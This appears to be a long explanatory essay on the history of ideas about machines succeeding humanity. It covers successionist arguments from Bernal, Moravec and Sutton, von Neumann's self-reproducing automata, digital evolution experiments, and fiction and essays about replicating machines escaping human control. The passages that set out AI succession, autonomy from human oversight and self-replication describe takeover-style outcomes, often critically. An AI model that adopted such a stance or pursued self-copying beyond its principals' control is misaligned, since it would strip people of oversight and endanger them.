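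Campbell welcomed the succession that Wright dreaded. In *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines and people of the twenty-sixth century work together happily. The machines reason slowly and without error, while the best human scientists leap to conclusions they cannot justify. Most people have no useful work and spend their time on games. The population has fallen by about 99.98%, from nearly ten billion in 2100 to barely two million in 2500, and Campbell does not say why. The remaining people die when invaders from another star attack with a beam that kills everything alive but leaves machines unharmed.

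To fight the invaders, the machines pool all their knowledge in a new brain, F-1, which they finish in a day. F-1 uses a scientist's half-formed idea about the hydrogen atom to build F-2, which runs on a far greater source of energy. The work burns out F-1's generators. F-2 could repair them, but decides that "it is not worth it, my type is better" and dissolves F-1 into atoms. F-2 finds a screen against the beam too late to save more than two people. It then builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and uses it to make a being of pure force.

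This being tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient, and attacks it. F-2 destroys it with a stronger beam from the power plant and tries again. The second being is benevolent and sends the invaders home without killing them. F-2 acts as a breeder, making two variants and keeping the one that did not attack it. It could do this only because the power plant was still stronger than F-2's offspring. Campbell never explains why the second attempt turned out better. F-2 tells the story 125,000 years later, as the last of its own type, and now calls that type poor and inefficient too.

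One of the two surviving scientists, Roal, concludes that humanity's disappearance is for the best. He reasons that life could begin by chance but a machine able to duplicate itself could not, so nature needed living things to build the first one. With that done, he says, nature "has removed the parasite" that would have held the machines back. This argument might explain why life had to come before machines, but it does not show that the end of life is good. For that he relies on the machines' freedom from disease and decay and on their rapid improvement. The scientist J. D. Bernal had argued in nonfiction in 1929 that mechanical beings could carry human evolution further, but Roal is content for them to continue without humans.

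### What the stories added to Butler, and what they left out

Campbell's largest addition was to have machines design other machines as well as build them. Butler's machines improved because people improved them, and Marshall's varied by accident. Designing their own successors makes Campbell's machines more independent of humans but less like organisms that evolve in Darwin's sense. F-1 plans and builds one successor, and no rival designs multiply at different rates. Apart from F-2's choice between two beings of force, the "evolution" in the story's title is closer to engineering than to natural selection.

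Butler had already written that machines improve faster than living things, but Campbell gave a new reason for it. Each machine is better than its maker at building the next one, so F-1 and F-2 solve overnight a problem that had defeated human scientists for centuries. The mathematician I. J. Good turned this idea into a serious argument in the 1960s. These stories made less use of Eliot's idea that the machines replacing us would be unconscious. Campbell's narrator says that F-1 reached "the slight quiver of consciousness" before it could think, and Roal's cheerful view of machine heirs is much easier to accept if the heirs are conscious.

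Butler argued that economic selection prevents owners from ceasing to improve their machines, but most of these works left that out. Čapek kept part of it, because his robots spread as cheap labour. In the other stories, people give way through idleness and dependence, have too few children, or are killed by invaders. Succession therefore looks like a failure of character or bad luck, whereas in Butler's account hard-working and sensible owners would bring it about by running their businesses well.

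Butler's picture of machines that use humans to evolve survived in the magazines. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), two explorers find robots from another world, which have lived in caverns under the Earth since their spaceship had an accident tens of thousands of years before. The robots are amused to hear that humans think themselves the masters of their machines. Humans feed the machines, tend them and build better ones every year, and one robot describes the result as "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!" This is very nearly the view of the professor in *Erewhon*, who sees humans as part of the machines' reproductive system, although the resemblance does not prove that Manning had read the book. But Manning's robots think humans do this work because they mistakenly believe they are the masters, so people who saw the mistake could presumably stop, whereas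 Butler's machine owners could understand exactly what they were doing and still be unable to afford to stop.

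## The view that machine successors would continue human evolution

In Campbell's *The Last Evolution*, one of the last two people comforts himself that "the children of men still live", meaning the machines. Several scientists have seriously defended a similar view. They regard humanity as one stage in a longer development, and believe that what matters about it could pass to beings with very different bodies. If they are right, being succeeded by machines would be more like being succeeded by a new generation than like going extinct.

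### Bernal's replacement of the body

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal (1929) developed a version of this view in his first book, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. He argued that people change their surroundings so much faster than evolution changes people that the human body is effectively fixed. Better breeding would be slow, and flesh and blood would limit what it could achieve, so he preferred to alter the living body directly. Like Butler in "Lucubratio Ebria", he counted tools as additions to the body, from an ape's first stone to clothes and spectacles. But these all stay outside the skin, and Bernal thought the decisive step would be to build machinery into living tissue.

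He called the rest a fable. A physiologist breaks his neck, or his body wears out, and he has to give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive on fresh blood and connect its nerves to instruments. If such a life proves tolerable, it becomes the normal stage after an ordinary life. People spend 60 to 120 years in their original bodies, free to enjoy dancing, poetry and love-making, and then undergo a change that Bernal compared to a chrysalis. They emerge as brains in short, rigid cylinders, with an artificial heart and lungs, periscopes and microscopes for eyes, and limbs like a crustacean's.

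Bernal then reasoned that if surgeons can join a nerve to an electrical device, they can join it to another person's brain, by wire or by radio. Several brains in permanent contact would form a compound mind. Older members would pass on their memories before they died and new members would take their place, so the compound mind might live indefinitely. Synthetic parts would gradually replace brain cells, and he believed this would not interrupt consciousness. Eventually a new form of life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

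The strongest part of Bernal's case is that the change would be gradual. No single day would separate humans from machines, and the people at each stage would choose the next one. But small changes can still add up to a total loss. If an editor replaced a novel one word at a time, the final text could keep nothing of the original's spirit. Bernal needed a reason to think that the spirit of humanity would survive all the steps together, and he mostly assumed that it would.

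In *New Man*, a short commentary on Bernal, CRS objects that the surgery is also pointless. Bernal admitted that people with normal bodies could control the same machinery from outside, and a brain in a box is still the same brain. It might even think worse, because brains evolved together with bodies and a fever is enough to disturb both. CRS argues that if tools are already part of the human species, they can evolve while human bodies stay as they are. This is a good objection to the cylinders, but it has less force against linked brains, which could do things that no single brain can. And if humans leave all further evolution to their tools, the tools may no longer need them, as Butler feared.

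### Colonies in space and a divided humanity

The same book describes a second kind of evolution. Bernal imagined hollow globes about ten miles across, built largely from asteroids, each holding twenty or thirty thousand people and living on sunlight. A globe would reproduce by building another against its outer surface until the new one could support itself. The globes would come to differ and would compete for sunlight and for the stray matter they needed to grow. If new globes resembled their parents, the globes would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

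Bernal did not want artificial life to have the same freedom. He expected people to use it as an aid and to let it evolve freely only in experiments. He did not explain how that rule would hold among thousands of competing colonies, where a colony that broke it might gain an advantage.

Bernal also doubted that everyone would take part. He gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring", and thought it might divide humanity in two. Scientists, technicians and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would transform themselves. The rest would enjoy peace and plenty under their management, and would notice the change too late to stop it. He saw two obstacles to this split, science's need for talented recruits from every class and scientists' loyalty to the rest of humanity, but expected both to weaken with time.

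Bernal wrote that if the transformed people moved into space, the Earth might become a "human zoo", run so well that its inhabitants would not know they were being watched. If there was no room for both kinds, the transformed would reduce the numbers of the others in what he called self-defence. From one point of view, he wrote, "the humanity that counts" would have changed as a whole and left only the stupid and the stubborn behind. This view preserves the continuity of the human race by excluding most of its members. In his 1968 foreword, Bernal wrote that the closing chapters, which include this forecast, needed the most alteration.

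### Teilhard's convergence

Bernal left open whether compound minds would merge into a single intelligence or multiply and come into conflict, though he leaned towards conflict. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and fossil hunter, expected them to merge. His book *The Phenomenon of Man* came out in French in 1955, the year he died. The fullest critical account of its argument is a hostile 1961 review, also titled *The Phenomenon of Man*, by the British biologist Peter Medawar. He considered the book's style appalling but found a train of thought in it.

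Teilhard held that consciousness increases with complexity. In his view, all matter has an inner face as well as an outer one, so even a molecule contains a trace of mind. This trace grows as matter becomes more elaborately arranged, in cells and then in animals with larger and larger brains. In the ancestors of humans it passed a threshold, as water does when a little more heat turns it to steam, and the mind became aware of itself. Human thought then formed what Teilhard called the noosphere, a layer of mind around the Earth comparable to the layer of living things. He expected this layer to go on concentrating until it reached the Omega Point, a supreme consciousness in which people unite through love but remain distinct.

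The two men disagreed about whether evolution has a purpose. Bernal thought it had no destination. He expected each generation's wishes to change as it fulfilled them, and he called risky experiment "the essential quality of life". Teilhard believed the process would end in Christ. *The Significance of Teilhard de Chardin* explains that it reaches this end only when all of humanity acknowledges Christ as king together, rather than as individuals seeking private salvation.

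Bernal and Teilhard also gave machines different roles. In Bernal's account, machinery replaces the body and finally the brain. Teilhard, in a 1947 essay on the formation of the noosphere, welcomed radio, television and the first electronic computers because they connect human minds and speed up thought. He did not advocate machine successors, since his Omega unites human persons. But someone who did could use his law of complexity. If consciousness depends only on how complexly matter is arranged, a sufficiently complex machine would be conscious, and Eliot's planet of unconscious machines could not exist.

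Medawar did not think Teilhard had found a law. He complained that Teilhard used words such as "energy" and "force" as metaphors while claiming for them the authority they have in physics. Medawar accepted that evolution often produces more orderly and more integrated creatures, and that engineers can measure something like this as information. But nobody had shown that a quantity of information is a quantity of consciousness. He also found no scientific support for a main line of evolution leading to humans. Teilhard drew his evidence from lineages in which brains had grown. He excluded plants, and insects were a problem for his argument.

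Much of the review is abuse, but these points are sound and agree with Darwin, who denied that natural selection includes any law of advancement. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was more polite but hardly more favorable. Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023) reprints his complaint that people with opposite views could read the book with equal enthusiasm. Without Teilhard's law, a believer can still hope that minds will converge, but cannot claim that past evolution shows they will.

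### Moravec's genetic takeover

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the central role to the machines themselves. In *Mind Children* (1988) he borrowed an idea about the origin of life from the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first genes were clay crystals. Clay crystals grow and break, and the pieces grow again. If the pieces inherit the crystal's flaws, and some flaws help a crystal to spread, clay can evolve. Some crystals might then have gained an advantage by making organic molecules such as RNA. Once those molecules could copy themselves, they no longer needed the clay and displaced it. *The Origin of Life* explains that in this "genetic takeover", the old hereditary material makes the new one rather than changing into it.

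Moravec thought that a second takeover had begun. Besides their genes, people now inherit a large and growing body of knowledge through speech, libraries and computers. This culture still needs people to maintain it, but machines do more of the work each year. In his view, when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture will no longer need human biology, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*).

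The chemistry is doubtful. According to Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, which collects responses to the theory, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected it because nobody had convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay. The physicist Paul Davies agreed that the evidence was slight but thought the principle of takeover sound, and Moravec's argument requires only the principle. A greater difficulty is that, if the theory is right, the clay did not live on in its successors. Richard Dawkins, who also speculated that computers might lead a new takeover, noted in *The Selfish Gene* that if DNA did displace earlier replicators, no trace of them remains in living things.

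Moravec's view therefore also depended on the claim that machines would inherit what people most value in themselves, and this is its strongest part. A child inherits half of each parent's genes but can acquire what the parent has learned only through years of imperfect teaching. Moravec lamented that so much of a person's hard-won mental life dies with the body. A machine could receive such knowledge directly and might preserve more of a scientist's mind than her grandchildren do. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them.

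Moravec thought this could happen soon. In *After Life* (1989), he compared computers with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina delivers about a million results ten times a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions to compute each one, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 and estimated that matching the brain would take ten trillion instructions a second. The price of computing had been falling by a factor of 1,000 every twenty years. At that rate, a 1989 desk computer would take 40 years to become a million times more powerful, as his estimate required. The estimate covers only computing power, and he left the software to robotics and AI research.

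Moravec suggested one way robots might acquire decent behaviour. The household robots he imagined would learn from internal signals of success and trouble, and could model the minds of the people around them. A robot that registered trouble whenever its model showed someone in distress would learn to be kind. Buyers would presumably prefer such a robot, and their choices would act as a form of breeding, but only as long as people were the ones buying. Moravec expected intelligent machines to design their own progeny, and customers would then have no influence over which traits persisted.

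Moravec also wanted people to be able to join their successors. He wrote that it would be disappointing to spend a long life staring stupidly at machines while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help enough, because improved humans would still be made of protein and have slow neurons. In *Mind Children* he proposed uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, simulates a thin layer of the brain and lets the patient compare the simulation with the original. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and moves to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine. Ray Kurzweil later brought similar hopes to a much larger public.

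One objection is that the patient has died and left a good copy. If the surgeon had scanned the brain without destroying it, there would be two minds, and the original would hardly agree to die because the copy was doing well. Moravec replied that a person is a pattern, and that the material that carries it doesn't matter. But he also wrote that a mind hoping for immortality must keep adapting from within, so even on his view, an uploaded person who competed with purpose-built machines for long enough might keep very little of the original pattern.

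### The case for succession today

The most prominent current defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. In his talk abstract *The future of AI*, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He wants people to greet it with courage and pride and opposes central control based on fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports his view that part of humanity's role is to create intelligent machines that will in turn design new things.

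In a 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that no single authority speaks for humanity and can enforce a common policy. He said that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded from this that either AI or humans augmented by it will succeed present-day people, and that people can choose whether to regard these successors as their offspring.

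His first premise resembles Butler's argument from competition and is the most persuasive of the four. The last is less secure, because the most intelligent people are often not the most powerful. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that succession will come, not that people should take pride in it, just as knowing that they will die gives them no reason to be proud of dying.

Sutton also argues on moral grounds that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that they might eventually claim their place as our successors, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. If such systems have interests of their own, enslaving them would be wrong, and people should treat any that exist decently and perhaps share power with them. But this does not oblige anyone to create them, because a machine cannot be wronged if it is never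 built.

Some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, go further than Sutton. In 2022 the founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement, declared that they had no particular allegiance to biology as the medium of intelligence and life. They drew on thermodynamics to describe the growth of intelligence as a tendency of the physical universe that people should assist. Others who use the same label have a much more ordinary hope. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the investor Marc Andreessen wanted faster technological progress because it would make people richer and more capable, a goal that assumes humans will still exist.

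### Whether the outcome of evolution is good

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, had already answered the appeal to cosmic tendencies in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He argued that evolution might explain how people came to have good and bad impulses but gives no reason to prefer the good ones, since thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. He added that if the climate cooled enough, the fittest organisms might be lichens. He concluded that moral progress depends on resisting the struggle for existence, not imitating it. His grandson Julian Huxley was more hopeful about evolution and wrote the admiring introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's book.

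T. H. Huxley's argument refutes any defence of succession that rests only on its being the next step in evolution, but not one that names something valuable and shows that machines would have more of it. Moravec and Sutton both value knowledge and intelligence. Daniel Faggella makes the requirement of value explicit in his podcast series on what he calls a "worthy successor", for which he interviewed Sutton. In *Richard Sutton*, he asks how people should define and create such a successor, which implies that some successors would be unworthy.

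Many people would first require the machines to be conscious. Eliot imagined machines that were not, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the same possibility in 2004. Moravec believed that robots' internal models of the world were the beginnings of awareness and would develop into consciousness like ours. But this was only a belief, and a robot could use such a model to avoid the stairs whether or not it experienced anything. Bernal was unusually relaxed about the question. He thought that consciousness might finally vanish in a humanity that had turned into radiation, and remarked only that this might be an end or a beginning.

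Shared values are harder to specify. The publisher's description of Moravec's later book *Robot*, on AbeBooks, quotes him as saying that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values" and can therefore count as children of our minds. Full agreement would be too strict a requirement, since no generation agrees entirely with its parents. Bernal doubted that an educated Athenian would have thought modern civilisation worth all his efforts. But Athenians loved their children, feared pain and grieved for the dead, as people today do, because both inherited much the same nervous system. Machines would have these feelings only if someone built them in or the machines' own history produced them.

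The comparison with children also leaves out how the older generation dies. Parents usually hope that their children will outlive them, but they would not want their children to hasten their deaths. A successor might be conscious, wise and affectionate towards its own kind and still have killed everyone alive to take their place. The result might look good if judged only by what exists afterwards, but the people killed would have lost everything, and they could reasonably deny that the quality of their replacements made up for it.

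Some opponents of succession avoid arguing about what is valuable and say that everyone should be free to pursue their own desires. A contributor to the online discussion *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* replies that this principle leads to succession anyway. AI researchers would satisfy their desire to build powerful machines, and the machines would then satisfy theirs by taking over, perhaps without violating anyone's property rights. This reply works against a principle that places no limits on desire, but most people already accept such limits. For example, they do not think a chemist may make nerve gas just because he wants to.

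## The view that machines could reproduce and evolve without humans

Moravec's genetic takeover requires machines that can reproduce without human help. Marshall had assumed such a machine in a single sentence, and Čapek's robots acquired the ability by falling in love. Moravec had better grounds for the idea, because in 1948 the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could make another like itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, von Neumann hoped such machines would evolve until they could solve hard problems in science and engineering. He wanted better tools and did not argue that machines would replace humanity.

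### A machine that carries its own description

Von Neumann described a problem with machines reproducing in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in September 1948. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, along with the equipment for carrying the description out. So it ought to be more complicated than anything it makes, and each generation ought to be simpler than the last. Machine tools fit this pattern, since a lathe is more complicated than the parts it cuts. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated.

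To see whether machines could do the same, von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which simple parts float in unlimited numbers. There are about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut. A machine made of these parts floats among them, catches the ones it needs and joins them together. He warned that the choice of parts matters because, for example, if the parts could already reproduce, there would be nothing left to explain.

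His machine has three main components. Constructor A takes the description of any machine and builds that machine. Copier B takes a description and makes a second one, without acting on its contents. Controller C makes A and B work in the right order. Let φ(X) stand for the description of a machine X. If the combined machine A + B + C receives φ(X), C first has A build X. It then has B copy φ(X), inserts the copy into X, and sets the result loose:

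(A + B + C) with φ(X) produces X with φ(X).

This works for any X that can exist in the reservoir, so X can be A + B + C itself:

(A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C).

The offspring has everything its parent had, including the description, and can repeat the process. This is not circular, because an engineer could finish designing A, B and C before writing and attaching the description.

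The machine has to use the description twice, once by reading it and once by copying it, much as a cook might follow a recipe and then photocopy it for a friend. If A had to build the offspring's description as well as its body, the description would need to include a description of itself, which would need to include another, and so on forever. B avoids this by copying the marks without interpreting them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, identifies this double use as the key to avoiding the paradox.

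Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and B's work to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell. Cells do use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide, though biologists did not learn its structure until 1953. But he noted that a gene probably gives only general cues, whereas his machine needs a complete description of its offspring.

### Inherited errors and the complexity threshold

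In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann added a fourth component, D, which could be any device. If the description covers A + B + C + D, the machine reproduces itself and makes a D each time. He then asked what happens if one element changes at random.

Suppose D contains a screw with ten turns of thread. If an accident strips one turn from a machine's screw, its offspring's screw will still have ten, because A builds from the description, not from the parent's screw. But if the accident changes "ten" to "nine" in the description, A will build an offspring with a nine-turn screw, and B will copy the altered description, so later generations will inherit the mutation. A similar error in the part of the description that covers A, B or C would usually make the offspring sterile. Von Neumann thought most random changes would be fatal in this way, just as most mutations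 with large effects are fatal in animals.

The copier must therefore be accurate but not perfect. Take a description 100,000 symbols long. If B makes one error per million symbols, about 90% of the copies will be perfect and most of the rest will have a single error. If it makes one error per thousand, the average copy will have 100 errors and the line will soon die out. If it makes none, the machines will reproduce forever without changing.

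Inherited errors supply variation and heredity, two of Lewontin's three conditions. The third, differential reproduction, depends on what D does. If D catches floating parts, a better version will let the machine reproduce faster, and that version will spread. But if D makes ashtrays, a change in their design will not affect how fast the machine reproduces unless the ashtrays get in the way.

Von Neumann concluded that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so, while those below it can make only simpler ones. He thought the growth in complexity above the threshold might become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that this depended on how one defined a part and that he had no proper measure of complexity.

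Some things reproduce with far fewer parts. A growing crystal makes more of the same crystal, but von Neumann refused to count a process as self-reproduction unless it could also pass on mutations. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* therefore describes his threshold as the minimum for machines that can evolve, and notes that he knew of simpler ways to make copies. Ordinary crystals fail his test, though Cairns-Smith's clay would pass it if its flaws were inherited.

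The physicist Freeman Dyson later pointed out why complexity can keep growing above the threshold. Automaton A can build anything it is given a description of, so a lineage can become more complex through additions to the description while its basic machinery stays the same. Dyson thought that biology since 1948 had tended to confirm this. Von Neumann showed that the machinery permits such growth, but not that random errors would supply useful additions often enough. He said that the question of whether machines could evolve to be more efficient had to be stated more clearly before anyone could answer it.

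Von Neumann's floating parts were also too vague for a rigorous proof. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, he moved the problem to a cellular automaton, an endless grid of squares that are each in one of a fixed number of states, 29 in his version. At each time step, the same rule determines every square's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The machine is a pattern of squares that reproduces by growing an arm, which writes a copy of the pattern elsewhere on the grid. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that von Neumann first presented this work in public at Princeton in March 1953. He died in 1957, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed the unfinished work and published it in 1966.

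The machine and its description would have filled about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the 1950s. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) reported the first working version, which was somewhat simplified. By then, several people had made much simpler systems reproduce.

### Numbers, blocks, loops and programs

Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, went to Princeton in January 1953 and used the computer von Neumann's group had built. It did defence work during the day, so he ran his experiments at night. His simulated world was a row of squares (512, according to Rhizome), each empty or holding a small positive or negative whole number. Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* says he picked the starting numbers by shuffling playing cards.

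Barricelli ran his earliest trials by hand on graph paper. A 3 put a copy of itself three squares away in one direction, and a −3 did the same in the other. If two numbers landed in the same square, a different number appeared there, which counted as a mutation. The numbers adapted to their surroundings and settled into a stable state, but they never became anything more than numbers. In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, an English translation of his 1954 report, Barricelli (2026) concludes that Darwin's principle alone cannot explain how an evolutionary process like the biological one begins.

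Barricelli thought the missing ingredient was cooperation. He favoured the theory that a cell's genes descend from independent, virus-like organisms that joined together. So he changed the rules to let a number reproduce only with the help of another number in a particular place nearby. Groups of numbers then appeared that could reproduce only as groups. In runs of thousands of generations, one kind of group after another became dominant. Some were parasites, and some could repair damage. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli* reports that dominant groups often stayed the same for many generations and then suddenly gave way to others. Barricelli also made evolved groups compete with one another, and the results convinced him that evolution had made them better at surviving.

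Taylor (2026), in *Barricelli translation and commentary submitted*, calls Barricelli's 1954 report the first published account of computer experiments in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in man-made systems. The report shows that natural selection can work on numbers in a computer, as Spiegelman later showed for RNA in a test tube. It is less relevant to von Neumann's problem of how a machine could reproduce when its parts could not, because Barricelli wrote reproduction into the rules of his simulation.

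In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose described a similar system made of two kinds of wooden block, A and B, which could hook together as A-B or B-A. When he shook loose blocks from side to side in a narrow channel, they collided but never joined. If he first added a linked A-B pair, it tilted the blocks that struck it into the right position, and they formed more A-B pairs. A B-A pair produced only B-A pairs. The blocks had heredity, and the shaking supplied the energy, but nothing in this simple version produced new variants. Penrose later built longer chains that copied themselves somewhat as DNA does, and discussed how they might evolve.

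In 1958 the *Montreal Gazette* called the implications of a film of these blocks "tremendous—and a little terrifying" and expressed concern that an artificial replicator might get out of control, although the blocks could not leave their channel. That year, the American chemist Homer Jacobson published a version with model trains, in which a pair of carriages on a siding picked out passing carriages of the right types and assembled another pair on the next siding. He observed that living things are complicated arrangements of simple parts, while models like his were simple arrangements of complicated parts.

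In 1984, Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, presented a self-reproducing pattern of fewer than a hundred squares on von Neumann's grid. The pattern is a closed loop with an arm, and signals circulate around the loop. Where the arm joins the loop, each signal splits into two copies. One stays in the loop, and the other travels along the arm and makes its tip grow or turn. The arm eventually bends round to form a second loop, which breaks away with its own signals. Langton kept von Neumann's double use of the description but dropped the constructor that can build anything. As Pesavento notes, this showed that self-reproduction does not require universal construction. But Langton's loops make only identical loops, so they cannot evolve.

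Around 1990, the American biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which short programs copied themselves, evolved, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote an ancestor 80 instructions long that measured itself, copied itself into free memory and started the copy running. Each program served as its own description, because the processor ran the same instructions that the program copied. Ray added random errors, and programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying routine and used a neighbouring program's instead.

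These parasites were simpler and shorter than their ancestor, so they took less time to copy, but they could not multiply without hosts. Nobody had designed them or set a goal that favoured them. They spread because they reproduced quickly, like the tumours that Lewontin described. Tierra gave better evidence than Penrose's blocks that artificial lineages can produce unexpected results, though Ray still supplied the computer, the instructions and the first program.

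### What von Neumann's proof leaves out

Von Neumann's imagined self-reproducing machine floats among ready-made parts and never runs short of energy. He said in 1949 that taking these parts for granted left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. In his grid model, the machine needs no materials because its arm creates new squares of pattern from nothing.

Tim Taylor, in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution* (2015), points out that von Neumann's machines and others on such grids do not maintain or repair themselves. A physical machine would also have to clear away or recycle machines that have stopped working, or they would clutter its surroundings. *The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of the same history as *From Idea to Reality*, adds two requirements. The machine must be able to make all its own components, and it must be able to find all the raw materials where it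 works. The chapter calls a physical machine that fully meets the second requirement and can also make other things "a distant dream".

Some engineers of the 1950s were more hopeful. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would take their materials from air, water and soil and their energy from sunlight. They would start on seashores, and people would harvest them. He thought the work might take only five to ten years and cost $50–70 million if all went well. The machines would have to be small or thin, because a machine twice as long, wide and tall weighs eight times as much but catches only four times as much light. To be worth investing in, they would also have to double in number faster than money in a bank, which takes about 14 years to double at 5% compound interest.

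The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse suggested in 1957 that a whole workshop might reproduce even if none of its machines could do so alone. This resembles the "city or society" of machines that Butler's professor described in *Erewhon*, except that Zuse wanted to remove the people. Neither Moore nor Zuse built a complete machine of this kind.

Von Neumann claimed only that self-reproduction is logically possible, so these gaps do not refute his proof. But the proof does not show that robots could soon fill the Earth, which would also require mines, refineries, power supplies and repairs. By contrast, a program that copies itself needs only memory, processor time and access to both, because people have already built the computers. Later tests of whether AI models can replicate have therefore concerned copying software rather than building robots.

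Every self-reproducing thing relies on its surroundings to some extent. *The Next Evolution* describes a trade-off in which a machine that carries out more of its own reproduction has to be more complicated but can reproduce in more places. In Penrose's channel, the environment carries out most of the process, so the machine can be very simple but will reproduce almost nowhere else. The environment can also include people, as it does for the engines in *Erewhon*.

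### Why digital evolution has tended to stall

Digital organisms avoid most of these physical problems, and their generations can pass very quickly. Even so, they have tended to produce a burst of novelty and then stop changing in interesting ways, rather than becoming ever more complex.

Barricelli's later work shows one reason. In 1959 and 1960 he used an IBM computer to see whether his groups of numbers could learn a task. When two groups tried to occupy the same place, they played a simple board game called Tac Tix for it, and the computer used sixteen of each group's numbers as that group's strategy. In several runs, more of the groups came to play with some skill. The results were inconsistent, and in at least one run a parasite disrupted further improvement. Even a group that played perfectly could not have evolved further skills, because Tac Tix was the only activity in which skill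 brought an advantage.

The groups were also limited in what they could inherit. A group could reproduce only if its numbers stood in particular positions, so the numbers could not carry arbitrary information. Barricelli had fixed the rules by which the computer turned numbers into moves, so those rules could not evolve. In von Neumann's design, the description includes the constructor that reads it, so in principle the way descriptions are read could evolve too, although nearly every error in the constructor is fatal.

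The lack of rich surroundings matters too. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor examined Tierra and similar systems and found that the theory behind them usually neglected some requirements of creative evolution. He stressed the design of the environment and how individuals can affect one another. In Tierra, a program can run its neighbour's instructions but cannot overwrite them. Taylor's *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution* notes that this protection leaves programs relatively isolated by restricting how they can interact. Ray had a good reason for the protection, since programs that could freely overwrite each other might not have lasted long enough to evolve.

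The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask suggested in the early 1960s that machines would keep evolving if they had to keep adapting to one another. Barricelli and Ray both found that parasites and hosts do this for a while, but nobody knows how to make such a contest produce new abilities indefinitely. Doing so may require a much larger world, a better starting organism, or something nobody has thought of. Selection may not favour new abilities at all, since the best change for a Tierran program may be to become shorter.

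However, a lineage of machines can do damage even if it stops evolving. *The Next Evolution* warns that even very simple physical replicators might threaten humanity by using up matter, energy and space, much as an invasive species can ruin an island without being clever. Writers around 2000 called an extreme version of this fear "grey goo".

### Lineages beyond human control

Novelists had already imagined both clever and simple replicators. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the West, nearly defeated by the Soviet Union, builds small robots called claws, which make more of themselves in underground factories. The factories begin to design new models without human approval, and some of these get into both armies' bunkers by passing for a wounded soldier or a lost child. By the end, the models have started to make weapons against each other. People lose control of the claws because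 they handed first production and then design to machines for a military advantage, which is close to Butler's argument from competition.

Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) relies more on natural selection. A spaceship's crew lands on a planet where alien visitors abandoned self-reproducing machines millions of years earlier. The crew's biologist works out that the machines fought over energy and materials, and that the large and intelligent ones lost. The winners are tiny metal flies that are harmless alone but can gather into clouds and wipe the memories of people and robots. They have no plan for humanity, and the crew cannot bargain with them. Lem saw more clearly than most writers that evolution need not favour intelligence.

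Moore wrote that an artificial plant should be made unable to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". By von Neumann's account, this means preventing errors in the description from being passed on. Each machine could, for example, check its copies of the description against the original and discard any that differ. This is a sensible precaution, and for digital descriptions it takes fairly little computation. But it protects people only if every builder takes it, and it would not suit von Neumann or anyone else who wants to design machines through evolution.

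The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin expected such lineages to arise anyway. Their 1991 essay "Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution" was one of the first sustained arguments by a working scientist that artificial organisms could evolve beyond human control. Lo and Zhao (2026) summarise its main steps in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Early forms of artificial life depend on humans to reproduce and evolve, in a kind of symbiosis. Autonomous systems that modify themselves could then replace this relationship. Farmer and Belin concluded that people should act early to shape how artificial life evolves.

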